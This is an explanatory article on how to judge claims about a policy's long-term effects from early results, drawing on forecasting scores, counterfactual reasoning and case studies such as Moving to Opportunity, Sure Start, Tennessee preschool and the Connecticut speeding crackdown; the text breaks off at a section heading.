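# Judging claims about a policy's long-term effects before the results are in

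## What does it mean to say that a policy will work in the long run?

A long-horizon policy claim is a claim that a policy will cause a stated outcome about ten or more years from now. For example, supporters of public preschool promise that it will raise adult earnings, and opponents of a tariff predict that it will leave an industry weaker in 2040. Legislators and officials have to renew, amend or scrap such policies long before the outcome is known, so they rely on early results, the record of similar policies and forecasts. Programme evaluators, medical statisticians, economists and forecasting researchers have each worked on part of this problem, mostly in separate vocabularies, so the terms need to be defined first.

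### Forecasts of a state and forecasts of an effect

"Test scores will be higher in 2045" is a forecast of the state of the world, while "Test scores will be higher in 2045 than they would have been without the reform" is a forecast of the reform's effect. Suppose the average score is 500 today and 520 in 2045, but better-educated parents would have raised it to 530 without the reform. The first forecast was right, but the reform lowered scores by ten points. If the average instead falls to 490 when it would otherwise have fallen to 470, the reform worked even though the first forecast was wrong. An official who plans classrooms needs forecasts of the state of the world, since the number of pupils matters to her whatever its cause, but judging a policy requires a forecast of its effect.

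A policy's effect is the difference between what happens with the policy and what would have happened without it, which is called the counterfactual. Someone takes a tablet for a cold and is well after seven days. If the cold would have lasted eight days without the tablet, the eight-day cold is the counterfactual, and the tablet shortened the cold by one day. The effect is hard to judge because nobody ever sees the eight-day cold.

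Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, put this in symbols. For a unit *u* (a pupil, a town, a country), the effect of a treatment *t* relative to an alternative *c* is

$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u),$$

where the two terms are the outcomes the same unit would have under *t* and under *c*. Only one of them ever happens. A fourth-grader who spends the year on a new arithmetic course cannot also spend it on the old one. With a light switch people feel that they have seen both outcomes, but only because they assume the room would have stayed dark, and a bulb that had been flickering all evening would spoil the inference. School systems and economies are a good deal more like the flickering bulb. The formula also makes plain that an effect is always relative to something: the effect of a reform compared with doing nothing may be large, and its effect compared with spending the same money on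 smaller classes may be nil.

A randomised trial gets around the problem for groups, though never for a single pupil. Researchers let chance decide which pupils or schools get the programme. With enough of them, the two groups start out alike on average, even in ways the researchers don't know about, so a later gap between the averages estimates the average effect. Long-term claims are hard to test this way in practice, because a country cannot serve as its own control group and few governments will hold a programme back from half the applicants for twenty years. The UK Government's *Magenta Book* (2026), the guidance on evaluation for British officials, includes a chart that points evaluators towards experiments when outcomes show up early and towards "theory-based" methods for long-term interventions. These methods trace the causal steps by which a policy should work but give no precise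 estimate of the size of the effect, so the effects that take longest to appear also tend to be measured least precisely.

Forecasting research has mostly dealt with predictions of states, such as election results or growth rates, rather than predictions of effects. David Rhys Bernard made this point in a Manifund funding proposal, *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, which calls the two kinds "state" and "impact" forecasts. A good record at state forecasts is therefore only indirect evidence that someone can predict what a policy will do. It isn't obvious which task is harder. A forecaster who fails to foresee a recession gets the state wrong, but if the recession would have come with or without the policy, much of the error cancels out when the two cases are compared to estimate the policy's effect. However, checking an impact forecast requires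 an estimate of what would have happened without the policy.

### When to look, and how to score a forecast

The horizon of a forecast is the time between the forecast and the outcome it predicts. A forecast made on Monday about Saturday's weather has a horizon of five days. Resolution is the point at which someone can check the forecast against what happened. A bet on a football match resolves at the final whistle, but a bet that the club "will be a force again" may never resolve.

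The time path of a policy's effect is how its size and sign change between the policy's start and its resolution, and it need not be a straight line. A new exercise routine leaves most people sore in the first week and fitter by the twelfth, so a verdict in the first week would get the sign wrong. Woolcock's *The Importance of Time and Trajectories in Understanding Project Effectiveness* compares development projects to plants. Bare soil six months after planting is normal for an acorn but a bad sign for sunflowers. A bridge is useful the day it opens, but Woolcock cites a World Bank finding that even the fastest reformers among developing countries took 41 years to improve the rule of law by one standard deviation. He adds that some early successes turn out badly later. The University of Mississippi's *No straight line to change* warns that an evaluator who measures a decaying effect at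 its peak will overstate it, and one who stops before a delayed effect arrives will understate it.

Anyone whose policy has shown no results can compare it to an acorn and say that it will grow into an oak. The comparison helps only if the policy's backers say beforehand how they expect its effects to develop over time, and often they don't know. Woolcock (2009), in *Toward a plurality of methods in project evaluation*, wrote that development specialists know very little about the path to expect from any given type of project.

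People who cannot wait for a policy's final outcome can use intermediate indicators and base rates to judge it. An intermediate indicator is something measurable early that people think bears on the final outcome, such as a learner's score on a mock driving test before the real one. A base rate is how often, or how strongly, similar policies have worked in the past. For example, a homeowner whose builder promises a new kitchen in six weeks can ask how many of the builder's last ten kitchens took six weeks.

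The Brier score measures a forecast's accuracy once the outcome is known. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Someone who says 50% every day scores 0.25 whatever the weather. The score for a series of forecasts is the mean of the individual scores, as the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains.

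Forecasters get the best expected score, which is the lowest, by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes in a 70% chance can expect 0.21 if she says so (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49) and 0.30 if she announces certainty. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed the score to give weather forecasters no reason to misstate their views. Brier summed the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are double the modern ones. In his example, ten forecasts scored 0.19, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42, so the difference shows how much the forecaster's skill added to knowing how often it rained.

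Forecasts of effects can also be scored if a study measures the outcome. *Forecasting Social Science* analyzes a platform on which people predict research results. It covers 53,298 forecasts across 100 projects, 66 of which have results. It reports that forecasters overestimated effects on average, but their average forecast predicted fairly well which effects would be larger.

### Four claims inside "so far it is working"

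Three years into a reading reform, a minister announces that eight-year-olds' scores are up and that so far it is working. The reform's stated purpose is higher earnings in adult life. Her sentence contains four separate claims:

1. An indicator has moved: eight-year-olds score higher than they did three years ago.
2. The policy moved it.
3. The indicator bears on the final outcome, here adult earnings.
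4. The effect will last until that outcome arrives.

Each can fail while the others hold. Scores may have risen because a popular reading app spread through the country in the same years. Better reading may still raise earnings, and the gain may still last, but the reform didn't cause it. The UK Government lists the usual alternative explanations as broader trends, coincidence, other interventions and selection bias (the people whom a policy reaches may differ from the rest to begin with). Or the reform may have raised scores durably, but only because teachers drilled the format of the test, which won't raise pupils' later earnings. Statisticians call an indicator that stands in for the final outcome a surrogate, and it has to meet demanding conditions. Or the pupils may read better at eight, and reading may matter for earnings, but by sixteen everyone else has caught up, a pattern evaluators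 call fade-out.

The simplest claim, that an indicator has moved, can be false even when the policy is working. For example, scores might stay flat for three years when they would have fallen without the reform.

A debate over American monetary policy shows the difference between claiming that an indicator improved and claiming that a policy improved it. In November 2010 a group of economists, investors and commentators wrote to Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, about quantitative easing, the central bank's large-scale purchase of bonds to push down interest rates. In *An Open Letter to Ben Bernanke*, Asness, Boskin and colleagues doubted that the purchases would promote employment. Four years later unemployment had dropped from 9.8% to 6.1%, according to Bloomberg's *Fed Critics Say '10 Letter Warning Inflation Still Right* (2014). But unemployment usually falls after a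 recession, and the figures alone cannot show how far it would have fallen without the bond purchases. The economist John Taylor, one of the signatories, fairly asked where the evidence was that the policy had worked. The drop in unemployment did not provide that evidence, and it did not show that the critics were right either.

### Rewriting a vague claim

The same letter contained its own prediction that the purchases would "risk currency debasement and inflation". By 2014 consumer price inflation was muted. Bloomberg reached nine of the signatories, and every one who commented stood by the letter. The historian Niall Ferguson pointed to the word "risk" and to "the absence of a date". Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, said, "The clever thing forecasters do is never give a number and a date." James Grant, who publishes a newsletter on interest rates,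 said the inflation had appeared in asset prices on Wall Street.

Ferguson was partly right. A warning about a risk can be sound even if the danger never arrives, as with a warning about faulty wiring in a house that happens not to burn down. But such a warning needs a probability. The letter gave no probability, size or date, so a burst of inflation in any later year could count as fulfilling it, while no quiet year could count against it. Tetlock (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, complained that ordinary debate offers "lots of rhetorical cover" of this kind for failed forecasts. Similar vagueness is common in old long-range forecasts. For example, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but the prediction did not define "reliable".

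Decision analysts check for this with the clarity test, which Ronald Howard set out in *Decision Analysis* (1988). The test uses an imaginary clairvoyant who can read every future newspaper and instrument but has no judgement of her own. A claim passes if she could say whether the event occurred without asking what the speaker meant. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails. The example comes from *'Operationalizable' questions*, a set of guidelines for people who submit research questions. Claims about a policy's effects are harder to settle because the clairvoyant can see only the future that happens, not the one that would have happened without the policy. She can settle such a claim only if the speaker has also said what observable comparison will stand in for that missing future.

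Now take "this school reform will pay off in a generation". Say the reform is daily small-group reading lessons for six-year-olds from September 2027, that 400 schools apply, and that the ministry picks 200 of them by lottery. (All the figures here are invented.) "Pay off" needs an outcome, and average earnings at age 30, from tax records, will do. "A generation" becomes 2051, when the first pupils turn 30. The comparison is with pupils of the same age at the 200 schools that lost the lottery. The size should come from the cost of the lessons: suppose they repay it if earnings rise by 3%. Last comes a probability. The claim now reads:

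> There is a 40% chance that average earnings in 2051, measured from tax records, will be at least 3% higher for pupils who were six in 2027 at the schools that won the lottery than for pupils of the same age at the schools that lost it.

The original speaker, who sounded so sure, may balk at 40%, and that is useful to find out. A forecast of 40% scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 if the gap reaches 3% and (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 if it doesn't.

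The promised effect also has to be large enough to distinguish from chance. With 30 pupils per school, there are 6,000 on each side. If the standard deviation of earnings is 70% of the average, chance alone will typically put the two groups about 1.3% apart, and somewhat more because classmates tend to resemble each other. A promised gain of 3% is then just about detectable, but if the promised gain were half a percent, the results in 2051 would do little to settle the disagreement.

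Officials already have templates that cover part of what such a claim needs. The UK Government recommends objectives that are specific, measurable, achievable, realistic and timebound, and for experiments a checklist of population, intervention, control group, outcome and time period. The list for objectives omits a comparison, the list for experiments omits the size of the effect, and both omit a probability. If the reform goes to every school at once, no lottery can provide a comparison group, so the speaker has to name a weaker comparison, such as pupils a year too old to benefit. People will dispute that choice, but they can do so in 2027, before anyone knows which side the results will favour.

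The reform's supporters may rightly object that the rewritten sentence covers less than the original, because they had health, citizenship and a love of books in mind as well as earnings. In a master class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock conceded that questions that resolve rigorously have to be "micro", while the debates that matter are about big things. His remedy was to ask a cluster of small questions around each big one. For the reading reform, the cluster might include years of schooling, hospital admissions and library loans, each with its own date and probability. It can also include earlier dates on the expected time path, such as the gap in reading scores at age eight and in exam results at sixteen, so that supporters have to state how large the effect should be by then.

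## How often are early verdicts overturned, and why?

A supporter of the reading reform who has promised a gap in scores by age eight will want to know how much to worry if none appears. Evaluators have followed only a few social programmes long enough to compare an early verdict with a late one. In the best-known cases, the late result changed the verdict, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

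### Moving to Opportunity

In the late 1970s, under a court order, Chicago began helping black families in segregated public housing to move through the Gautreaux Program. Children who moved to the suburbs did worse at school at first. Seven to ten years later, they were less likely to drop out than children who had moved within the city, and more likely to attend a four-year college. But families weren't randomly assigned to the suburbs or the city, so the two groups may have differed before they moved. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development set up an experiment, Moving to Opportunity, to remove that doubt (Orr, Feins and colleagues, *Moving to Opportunity Interim Impacts Evaluation*, 2003).

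Between 1994 and 1998, 4,604 families in the poorest parts of Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York entered a lottery. One group won a rent voucher that for the first year could be used only in neighbourhoods with a poverty rate below 10%, along with help finding a home there. A second group won an ordinary voucher without that restriction. The control group received no voucher and could stay in public housing.

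After two and a half years, adolescent boys in the programme in New York scored 6 to 19 points higher in reading and mathematics than boys still in public housing, and children of all ages in Baltimore had also gained. After five years, only the Baltimore children had kept their lead. Across the five cities, children who moved did no better at school than the control group, whatever their age when they moved, according to Education Week's *Housing Experiment for Poor Found to Lack School Payoff* (2006). Jeanne Brooks-Gunn, one of the researchers, thought the schools explained the lack of improvement. Most families had moved to districts where schools were only slightly better, and just 14% of the children attended a school with scores above the state median.

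Orr and colleagues warned that it was "too soon to conclude" that finding no difference meant there was no effect. But the final official evaluation, 10 to 15 years after the lottery, again found no gain in the children's earnings.

The verdict changed when *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* (Chetty, Hendren and Katz, 2016) linked the children to federal tax returns up to 2012, by which time many more of them had reached their mid-twenties. Among those under 13 at the time of the lottery, the offer of a restricted voucher raised yearly earnings by $1,624. Only 48% of their families used the voucher, so the gain for a child who moved was about twice as large, at $3,477, or 31% of the control group's average of $11,270. The offer also raised college attendance at ages 18 to 20 from 16.5% to 19%. Children who were 13 to 18 at the lottery showed no gain, and their estimated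 loss of $967 in earnings is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

The economists' explanation is that the benefit depends on how many years of childhood someone spends in the better neighbourhood. They fitted a straight line to the effect of the offer, *E*, in dollars of yearly earnings, by the child's age at the lottery, *a*:

$$E = 4823 - 364a$$

The line crosses zero at about 13. Counting the years left until 18, instead of the years since birth, gives the same line in another form:

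$$E = 364\,(18 - a) - 1729$$

On this reading, each year of childhood in the new neighbourhood adds $364, and the disruption of moving costs $1,729 once. A child needs nearly five years there to come out ahead. A child who moves at eight has ten years there and gains about $1,900, while one who moves at fifteen has three and loses about $600. These figures are rough because the standard error on the $364 is about $200.

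The experiment alone cannot prove this account, because everyone who moved younger also spent longer in the new neighbourhood. Years of exposure may not matter, and moving may hurt teenagers more than younger children. Two other findings support the exposure explanation. Ordinary vouchers, which cut neighbourhood poverty by about half as much as restricted ones, produced about half the gain in earnings. And a study of more than five million families who moved around the country had already found that the benefit to children grew steadily with each year in a better area.

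The earlier evaluators had not blundered. Chetty and colleagues reran their analysis under the limits that earlier teams had worked with, and the gain disappeared each time:

| Children's age at the lottery | Age when earning | Tax years | Effect of the offer on yearly earnings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | 24 or over | 2008–2012 | +$1,624 | $662 |
| All ages | 24 or over | 2008–2012 | +$303 | $578 |
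| Under 13 | 24 or over | 2008 only | +$1,841 | $1,340 |
| Under 13 | 16 to 21 | 1999–2012 | −$31 | $230 |

Pooling all ages offsets the gains of younger children with the losses of older ones. In the 2008 data alone, the effect is already about as large as it was later, but 552 observations are too few to distinguish it from chance. There was no effect between ages 16 and 21, and it appeared only once the children had finished their education and started work.

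A gain that appears in one subgroup after a disappointing overall result deserves suspicion, because anyone who splits a sample often enough will find a group that did well by chance. To check, the economists shuffled the lottery results 5,000 times and looked at 12 subgroups in each shuffle. A subgroup matched the under-13s across five main outcomes in fewer than 1% of the shuffles. Before they opened the data, the economists had also expected a gain in that group because of the larger study of movers.

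The early verdict held for the parents. Adults who moved had better mental and physical health, but they saw no gain in earnings at any point in the ten years after the lottery, even as they spent more time in better neighbourhoods. Chetty and a different team have since found the same split between adults and children in HOPE VI, a federal programme that spent about $17 billion replacing old housing projects with mixed-income developments. Adult earnings barely improved, but children who grew up in the new developments earned about 16% more as adults, according to Business Report's *Study: Mixed-income housing pays off, just not right away* (2026).

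### Sure Start

Sure Start began in England in 1999. Its local centres offered families with young children health services, play sessions, childcare and parenting advice in one place. The government ruled out a randomised trial, so the national evaluation compared 150 areas that had a programme with 50 that were waiting for one. *Effects of Sure Start local programmes on children and families* (Belsky, Melhuish and colleagues, 2006) drew on interviews with the families of children aged nine months or three years, about 16,500 in the Sure Start areas and 2,600 in the others.

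Researchers studying Sure Start in its early years found small differences, some favourable to the programme and some not. Three-year-olds whose mothers were not teenagers behaved somewhat better in Sure Start areas than elsewhere, apparently because of better parenting. Children of teenage mothers behaved worse there. Verbal ability was also lower there among children of teenage mothers, lone parents and workless households. The researchers suggested that families with more resources might be taking up services at the expense of those who needed them most. They urged caution because the programmes were only a few years old and the study covered a single point in time. Community Care had already reported the findings from a leak, in *Sure Start is failing to improve children's lives* (2005), nine months before the paper and its cautions were published.

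The evaluators later followed more than 7,000 of the children to age five, according to the Department for Education. They still found no gain in cognitive skills, though homes were calmer and children healthier. By 2021–22, governments had cut spending to 73% below its 2009–10 level, and at least 1,340 centres had closed.

Meanwhile the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), an economic research institute in London, was tracing the children through school, hospital and police records. It published results in stages from 2019. *The short- and medium-term effects of Sure Start on children's outcomes* (Carneiro, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) brings them together and replaces the earlier reports. Its method, difference-in-differences, compares children born just too early to use a new local centre with children from the same area born in time for it, then subtracts the change over the same years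 in similarly deprived areas with no centre nearby. If scores rose by five points where a centre opened and by three where none did, the estimated effect would be two points.

At age five, children who had lived within 2.5 kilometres of a centre scored 2.1% of a standard deviation higher, a difference too small to tell from zero. The gap was 3.5% at seven, 6.1% at eleven and 4.7% at sixteen, all statistically significant. These effects are modest, and the one at sixteen is worth about a tenth of a grade in each of English, mathematics and science. But they are averages over every child who lived nearby, including those who never attended a centre.

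The centres increased hospital admissions at first and reduced them later. An extra centre for every 1,000 young children raised the chance of admission by 10% at age one and lowered it by 8.5% at fifteen. At the programme's peak that meant about 6,700 more admissions of one-year-olds each year, and over 13,000 fewer among children aged 11 to 15. An evaluation that stopped at age one would have found only the increase. The IFS report offers a plausible explanation. Toddlers who play together catch infections from each other and build up immunity before they start school. Advice at the centres may also have led more parents to take their children to a doctor early, which would help them manage conditions such as asthma later.

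Support for special educational needs followed a similar pattern. More children received it at five, probably because staff spotted problems sooner, but fewer did at seven, eleven and sixteen. The results for crime were less favourable. Children with access to a centre were 11% more likely to have received a police caution by sixteen, and a 6% fall in convictions could have been due to chance.

The IFS findings only partly contradict the first evaluation. The two nearly agree on cognitive skills at age five, where the first evaluation found no gain and the IFS found an overall gain too small to be sure of. They conflict more sharply on the poorest families. The first evaluation found harm among them, whereas the IFS found that the fall in hospital admissions was concentrated in the poorest 30% of neighbourhoods, and that test scores at seven rose most among children eligible for free school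 meals. The IFS method is the better guide here, because the first evaluation was a snapshot and could not separate the programme's effects from existing differences between areas.

The programme had also changed. Belsky, Melhuish and Barnes, who worked on the national evaluation, report that by 2005 the research evidence had helped to turn the loosely defined local programmes into Children's Centres, which had more specific guidelines. The early verdict may therefore have contributed to its own reversal. The IFS found earlier and later centres about equally effective, which suggests that the redesign explains little of the reversal. But its estimates for later centres and for crime changed considerably when it updated its statistical weighting in 2025.

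Even the IFS verdict is provisional about the outcome that matters most to the Treasury. The report estimates the benefits of Sure Start at about £2 for every £1 spent, or £5.5 billion for each year's children. Roughly nine-tenths of that sum is future earnings, and the tax on them, which the researchers predicted from exam results at sixteen and nobody has yet observed.

### Preschool in Tennessee and Boston

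In Tennessee, by contrast, good early results did not last. Researchers at Vanderbilt University followed nearly 3,000 children, some of whom had won places in the state's preschool programme by chance. At the end of the preschool year, the children who had attended showed strong signs of being ready for school. The others soon caught up, and by the end of second grade the children who had attended were behind (Education Week, 2015).

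*Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior* (2022) extended the comparison to sixth grade, when the children were about twelve. Those who had attended had lower scores, more behaviour problems and more referrals to special education. Dale Farran, one of the lead researchers, told The Hechinger Report in *Behind the findings of the Tennessee pre-K study* that the results were "alarming". Because chance had decided who got a place, the results are hard to attribute to the kind of family that applies for preschool.

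The study does not show that preschool is bad for children in general, because it compares Tennessee's programme with whatever the other children did that year. Reason's *State-Run Pre-K Resulted in Worse Educational, Behavioral Outcomes for Kids* notes that some of them went to Head Start, the federal preschool programme, or were cared for at home. Farran has stressed how much prekindergarten programmes vary, and Tennessee has since tried to improve its own. Referrals to special education are also an ambiguous measure because, as Sure Start showed, they can rise when teachers notice more. Early studies found that preschool reduced the need for special education, but *Special Education Outcomes for Students Attending a State-Funded Pre-K Program* (2026), which uses the same trial, describes the results of recent large programmes as mixed.

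Sixth grade may be too early to judge a preschool programme, as a study in Boston shows. In 2021 the economists Guthrie Gray-Lobe, Parag Pathak and Christopher Walters reported on more than 4,000 children who had applied to the city's public preschools between 1997 and 2003, when oversubscribed schools admitted children by lottery. Attending made no detectable difference to children's scores on state tests, which begin in third grade. But it raised the share who went straight on to college by about eight percentage points, and it reduced juvenile incarceration. Judged by test scores alone, the programme would have looked like a failure at any point from third grade on.

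It is still unclear whether anything similar will happen in Tennessee. At sixth grade, the gap there was negative and behaviour had worsened, whereas Boston had no gap and behaviour improved. The Boston result therefore gives supporters of Tennessee's programme a reason to keep measuring, but little reason to expect later results to favour it. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Children's Longitudinal Development from Pre-K through High School as Disrupted by COVID-19* (2021) describes a four-year grant to follow the Tennessee children through high school.

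### Baby's First Years

Sometimes an early verdict changes because the early result was too weak to support it. In Baby's First Years, an American trial, 1,000 low-income mothers received either $333 or $20 a month in cash, assigned by lottery, starting shortly after they gave birth. In January 2022, Sonya Troller-Renfree and colleagues reported on brain recordings from 435 of the babies at about age one. Babies in the high-cash group showed more high-frequency activity, which earlier research had linked to better language and thinking skills later on. However, the differences were not statistically significant at the usual threshold after the researchers corrected for testing several frequency bands.

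In 2025 Kimberly Noble, Katherine Magnuson and colleagues reported on the children at age four. They found no significant difference between the groups in language, self-control and planning, social and emotional problems, or high-frequency brain activity, which had looked promising at age one. The payments were still arriving, so the result can't be explained by the usual fade-out after a programme ends. Government relief payments during the pandemic reached both groups, which may have blurred the comparison. Another explanation is that much of the difference at age one was noise. A later effect on schooling remains possible, as in Boston, but the brain recordings no longer give much reason to expect it.

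### Why an evaluator needs a theory of the path

An evaluator who does not know what path to expect, Woolcock argues, can mistake a failure for a success or a success for a failure. The cases above supply examples of both mistakes, and of most of the shapes that an effect can take:

| Time path | Example | Why an early reading misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | Earnings of the younger Moving to Opportunity children through their twenties | It has the right sign but is too small |
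| Delay | The same children's earnings between 16 and 21 | Young people still in education earn little, whatever their prospects |
| Fade-out | Test gains of New York boys in Moving to Opportunity, gone by year five | The comparison group catches up, or the initial push wears off |
| Late re-emergence | Boston's college gains after years of flat test scores | The tests don't measure what carries the effect |
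| Early cost, later gain | Hospital admissions under Sure Start | The cost is part of how the benefit comes about |
| Early gain, later harm | Preschool in Tennessee | The first tests reward skills that other children soon pick up |

The explanation in the last row is a guess. It accounts for why the children lost their lead but not for why they then fell behind, which nobody has convincingly explained. Boston's place in the table is also uncertain. Without a test at the start of school, we can't tell whether the effect disappeared and came back or had never shown up in tests.

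The outcomes of one policy can follow several of these paths at once. Under Sure Start, hospital admissions rose and then fell, while exam results improved gradually, so an evaluator has to assess each outcome separately.

Woolcock says expectations about the path can come from raw experience, solid theory or regular measurement. He considers regular measurement the most defensible, according to Feedback Labs' *At what point in the future do we evaluate program success?* (2015), a post that applies his argument to Moving to Opportunity. Regular measurement would catch the decline in Tennessee, but it would have helped much less with Moving to Opportunity. Researchers measured that programme at two years, at five and again after ten, and annual tests of the children would only have added more points to a flat line. The breakthrough came from the theory that benefits build up with years of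 childhood exposure, which implies that an evaluator should look at the youngest movers and wait until they are old enough to have jobs.

Feedback Labs also wonders whether the programme's staff could have learned what they needed sooner by asking the families. This would have worked for some outcomes, because parents knew early on that they felt safer and less stressed, but they couldn't have known what their eight-year-olds would earn at 25.

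The exposure theory also had the advantage of coming before the results. If the economists had found gains among teenagers and none among young children, someone could have explained that too, perhaps by saying that teenagers are closer to the job market. But the economists had already committed to the opposite pattern in their study of five million families.

### How common are reversals?

These cases became famous because they surprised people, so they are a poor guide to how often surprises happen. A programme that looks mediocre after three years and still looks mediocre after thirty attracts little attention. On the other hand, some late successes probably go unrecorded, because governments tend to close programmes that start badly, and researchers then have less reason to follow the participants.

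The cases also differ more than the word "reversal" suggests. An effect changed sign on roughly the same kind of measure in only two of them, Tennessee's school results and Sure Start's hospital admissions. In Moving to Opportunity and Boston, the early finding of no effect on test scores still stands, and the benefits appeared in a different outcome. In Baby's First Years, a tentative gain disappeared. These cases therefore give officials less reason than their reputation suggests to fear that a programme's early gains will turn into losses.

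A proper count of overturned verdicts would need hundreds of interventions, chosen without regard to how they turned out, each with an early and a late result. Social policy has no such collection, but online platforms come closer. The larger ones run over 10,000 experiments a year, showing a random group of users a changed page or ranking and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. Most of these tests last no more than a few weeks, but the companies care about what users will do over months and years.

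*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, August 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The participants largely agreed that effects rarely change sign between the short and long run. They also thought that published work exaggerates the problem, because reversals make better stories. Microsoft's experimenters, for instance, could not find a test in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

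The most systematic evidence comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used the first 14 days of data from 200 tests, with 1,098 variants in total, to predict the effects at day 63. Conclusions based on the predictions agreed with those based on the actual 63-day results about 95% of the time.

That figure overstates the forecaster's skill, because many product changes do nothing measurable, and two readings of "no clear effect" agree without any skill. Zhang and colleagues also found that the early prediction picked out only 65% of the changes worth launching, meaning those with a clearly positive effect at day 63. Of the changes it recommended, 79% held up. *PROXIMA* (2026), a paper on the reliability of short-term metrics, calls this second figure the prediction's precision.

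Suppose the late verdict is "launch" for 100 of every 1,000 variants. The early prediction identifies 65 of them, misses 35, and wrongly selects about 17 others. The early and late verdicts therefore differ on about 52 variants and agree on about 95%. But always saying "don't launch", without looking at any data, would match the late verdict 90% of the time.

The size of an effect is less stable than its sign. A change to the notification badges on Pinterest's app raised daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run. The music service Pandora found that the effect of playing more or fewer advertisements could more than double between two months and a year. If a policy has to repay its cost, a shift that large can matter as much as a change of sign.

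Many of the exceptions involve the quality of what users see. Facebook loosened its feed's quality rules for a random group of users, including the rules that held back clickbait and pages that exist mainly to carry advertisements. After a month, these users were more active on most measures, viewing about 0.4% more posts and other items. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. An experiment at Bing suggests why. When the search engine deliberately gave people worse results, they searched more to finish the same task, which looks like engagement, but they gradually lost confidence in it and came back less often.

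Improvements in quality can do the opposite, reducing use at first and increasing it later. Facebook found that sending only relevant notifications reduced the time people spent on the site at first and increased it within a year. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was rising relative to the comparison group.

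### From weeks on a website to decades of policy

Later results are easier to predict in the platforms' tests than in social policy, so the Netflix result is not a reason to trust early results in general. Netflix's researchers used a measure at two weeks to predict the same measure at nine weeks, whereas supporters of preschool have to predict a thirty-year-old's salary from a five-year-old's vocabulary. A redesigned web page is also still in place on day 63, but a year of preschool ends, and whether its gains last depends on the schools that follow. Base rates can show how quickly such gains fade on average, but this fade-out has no close equivalent in a test where the treatment never stops.

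Platforms can also learn from repetition, so that after hundreds of notification tests, a company knows roughly how the effect of a new notification will change over time. But the workshop's participants generally agreed that a rule learned from notifications could be very misleading if applied to changes in ranking, even within the same company. Housing vouchers differ from streaming video much more than ranking differs from notifications.

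The platforms have less evidence about effects over longer periods. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence on how effects develop is scarce. Companies reserve long experiments for their most important changes, and they usually stop a test early if the result is very good or very bad. The Netflix comparison ends after nine weeks, while Facebook's two reversals took a year or more to appear. Perhaps reversals become more common as time passes, or perhaps people only write about a two-year experiment when the result is strange. A minister with three years of results and a promise about 2051 needs to know which is true, but the published tests aren't enough to tell.

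## How much does "so far it is working" show?

Three years of higher reading scores are some evidence that a reform works. The evidence is stronger if the reform caused the rise, and if a reform that would eventually fail would have been less likely to produce the same rise.

### Trends and bad years

Suppose average scores were rising by two points a year before the reform and stood at 500 when it began. Three years later they stand at 506. The old trend would have brought them to 506 anyway, so the best estimate of the reform's effect is zero, even though the minister can announce a gain of six points. If scores had reached 509, the estimate would be three points. Both estimates assume the old trend would have continued without the reform. Trends can change, so evaluators prefer to have a comparison group as well.

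Governments also tend to act when things are at their worst. After an extreme year, a figure that fluctuates will usually move back towards its average whatever anyone does, which statisticians call regression to the mean. In the simplest case, if *m* is the long-run average, *x* is this year's figure and *r* is the correlation between one year and the next, the expected figure for next year is

$$m + r\,(x - m).$$

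Say a town averages 400 burglaries a year and *r* is 0.4. After a year with 500 burglaries, the council pays for night patrols. The expected figure for the next year is 400 + 0.4 × 100 = 440, so burglaries will probably fall by about 12% even if the patrols have no effect.

*Reforms as Experiments* (Campbell, 1969) points out that in any series of numbers, even pure noise, the point after a "highest so far" will on average be lower. Campbell thought that mistaking such a drop for the effect of a reform was probably the most common form of self-deception in writing about social reforms.

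His example was a crackdown on speeding in Connecticut. In 1955, 324 people died on the state's roads, a record for the decade. On 23 December, Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced that anyone convicted of speeding would lose their licence for 30 days. *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding*, by Campbell and Ross, traces what Ribicoff and his officials said over the following year. After three months there had been ten fewer deaths than a year earlier, and Ribicoff spoke of "positive proof" that people were driving better. By the end of June, deaths were down by 22, or 15%. Over the summer the gap nearly closed, and by early September the count was 194, against 195 the year before. Officials now pointed out that deaths had risen by 7% nationally. The year ended with 284 deaths, and Ribicoff credited the programme with saving forty lives.

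The record toll had probably prompted the crackdown, so a fall in 1956 was likely anyway. Deaths had risen more than twice as much in 1955 as they fell in 1956, and the fall was barely larger than those of 1952 and 1954, before the crackdown. Rhode Island, one of the neighbouring states Campbell and Ross used for comparison, had a similar rise in 1955 and an even larger fall in 1956.

A comparison group chosen by lottery removes the problem, because its members are just as likely to be having a bad year. In Camden, New Jersey, a coalition of health providers ran a programme for patients who used hospitals very heavily, and the coalition's founder won a MacArthur "genius grant" (Finkelstein, 2020, *Hospital spending and 'regression to the mean'*). The coalition then agreed to a randomised trial. Admissions among the programme's patients fell by 38 percentage points between the six months before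 they enrolled and the six months after, but admissions in the control group fell by a similar amount (Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues, 2020, *Health Care Hotspotting*). Within 180 days of leaving hospital, 62.3% of the programme's patients and 61.7% of the control group had been readmitted.

### No effect yet

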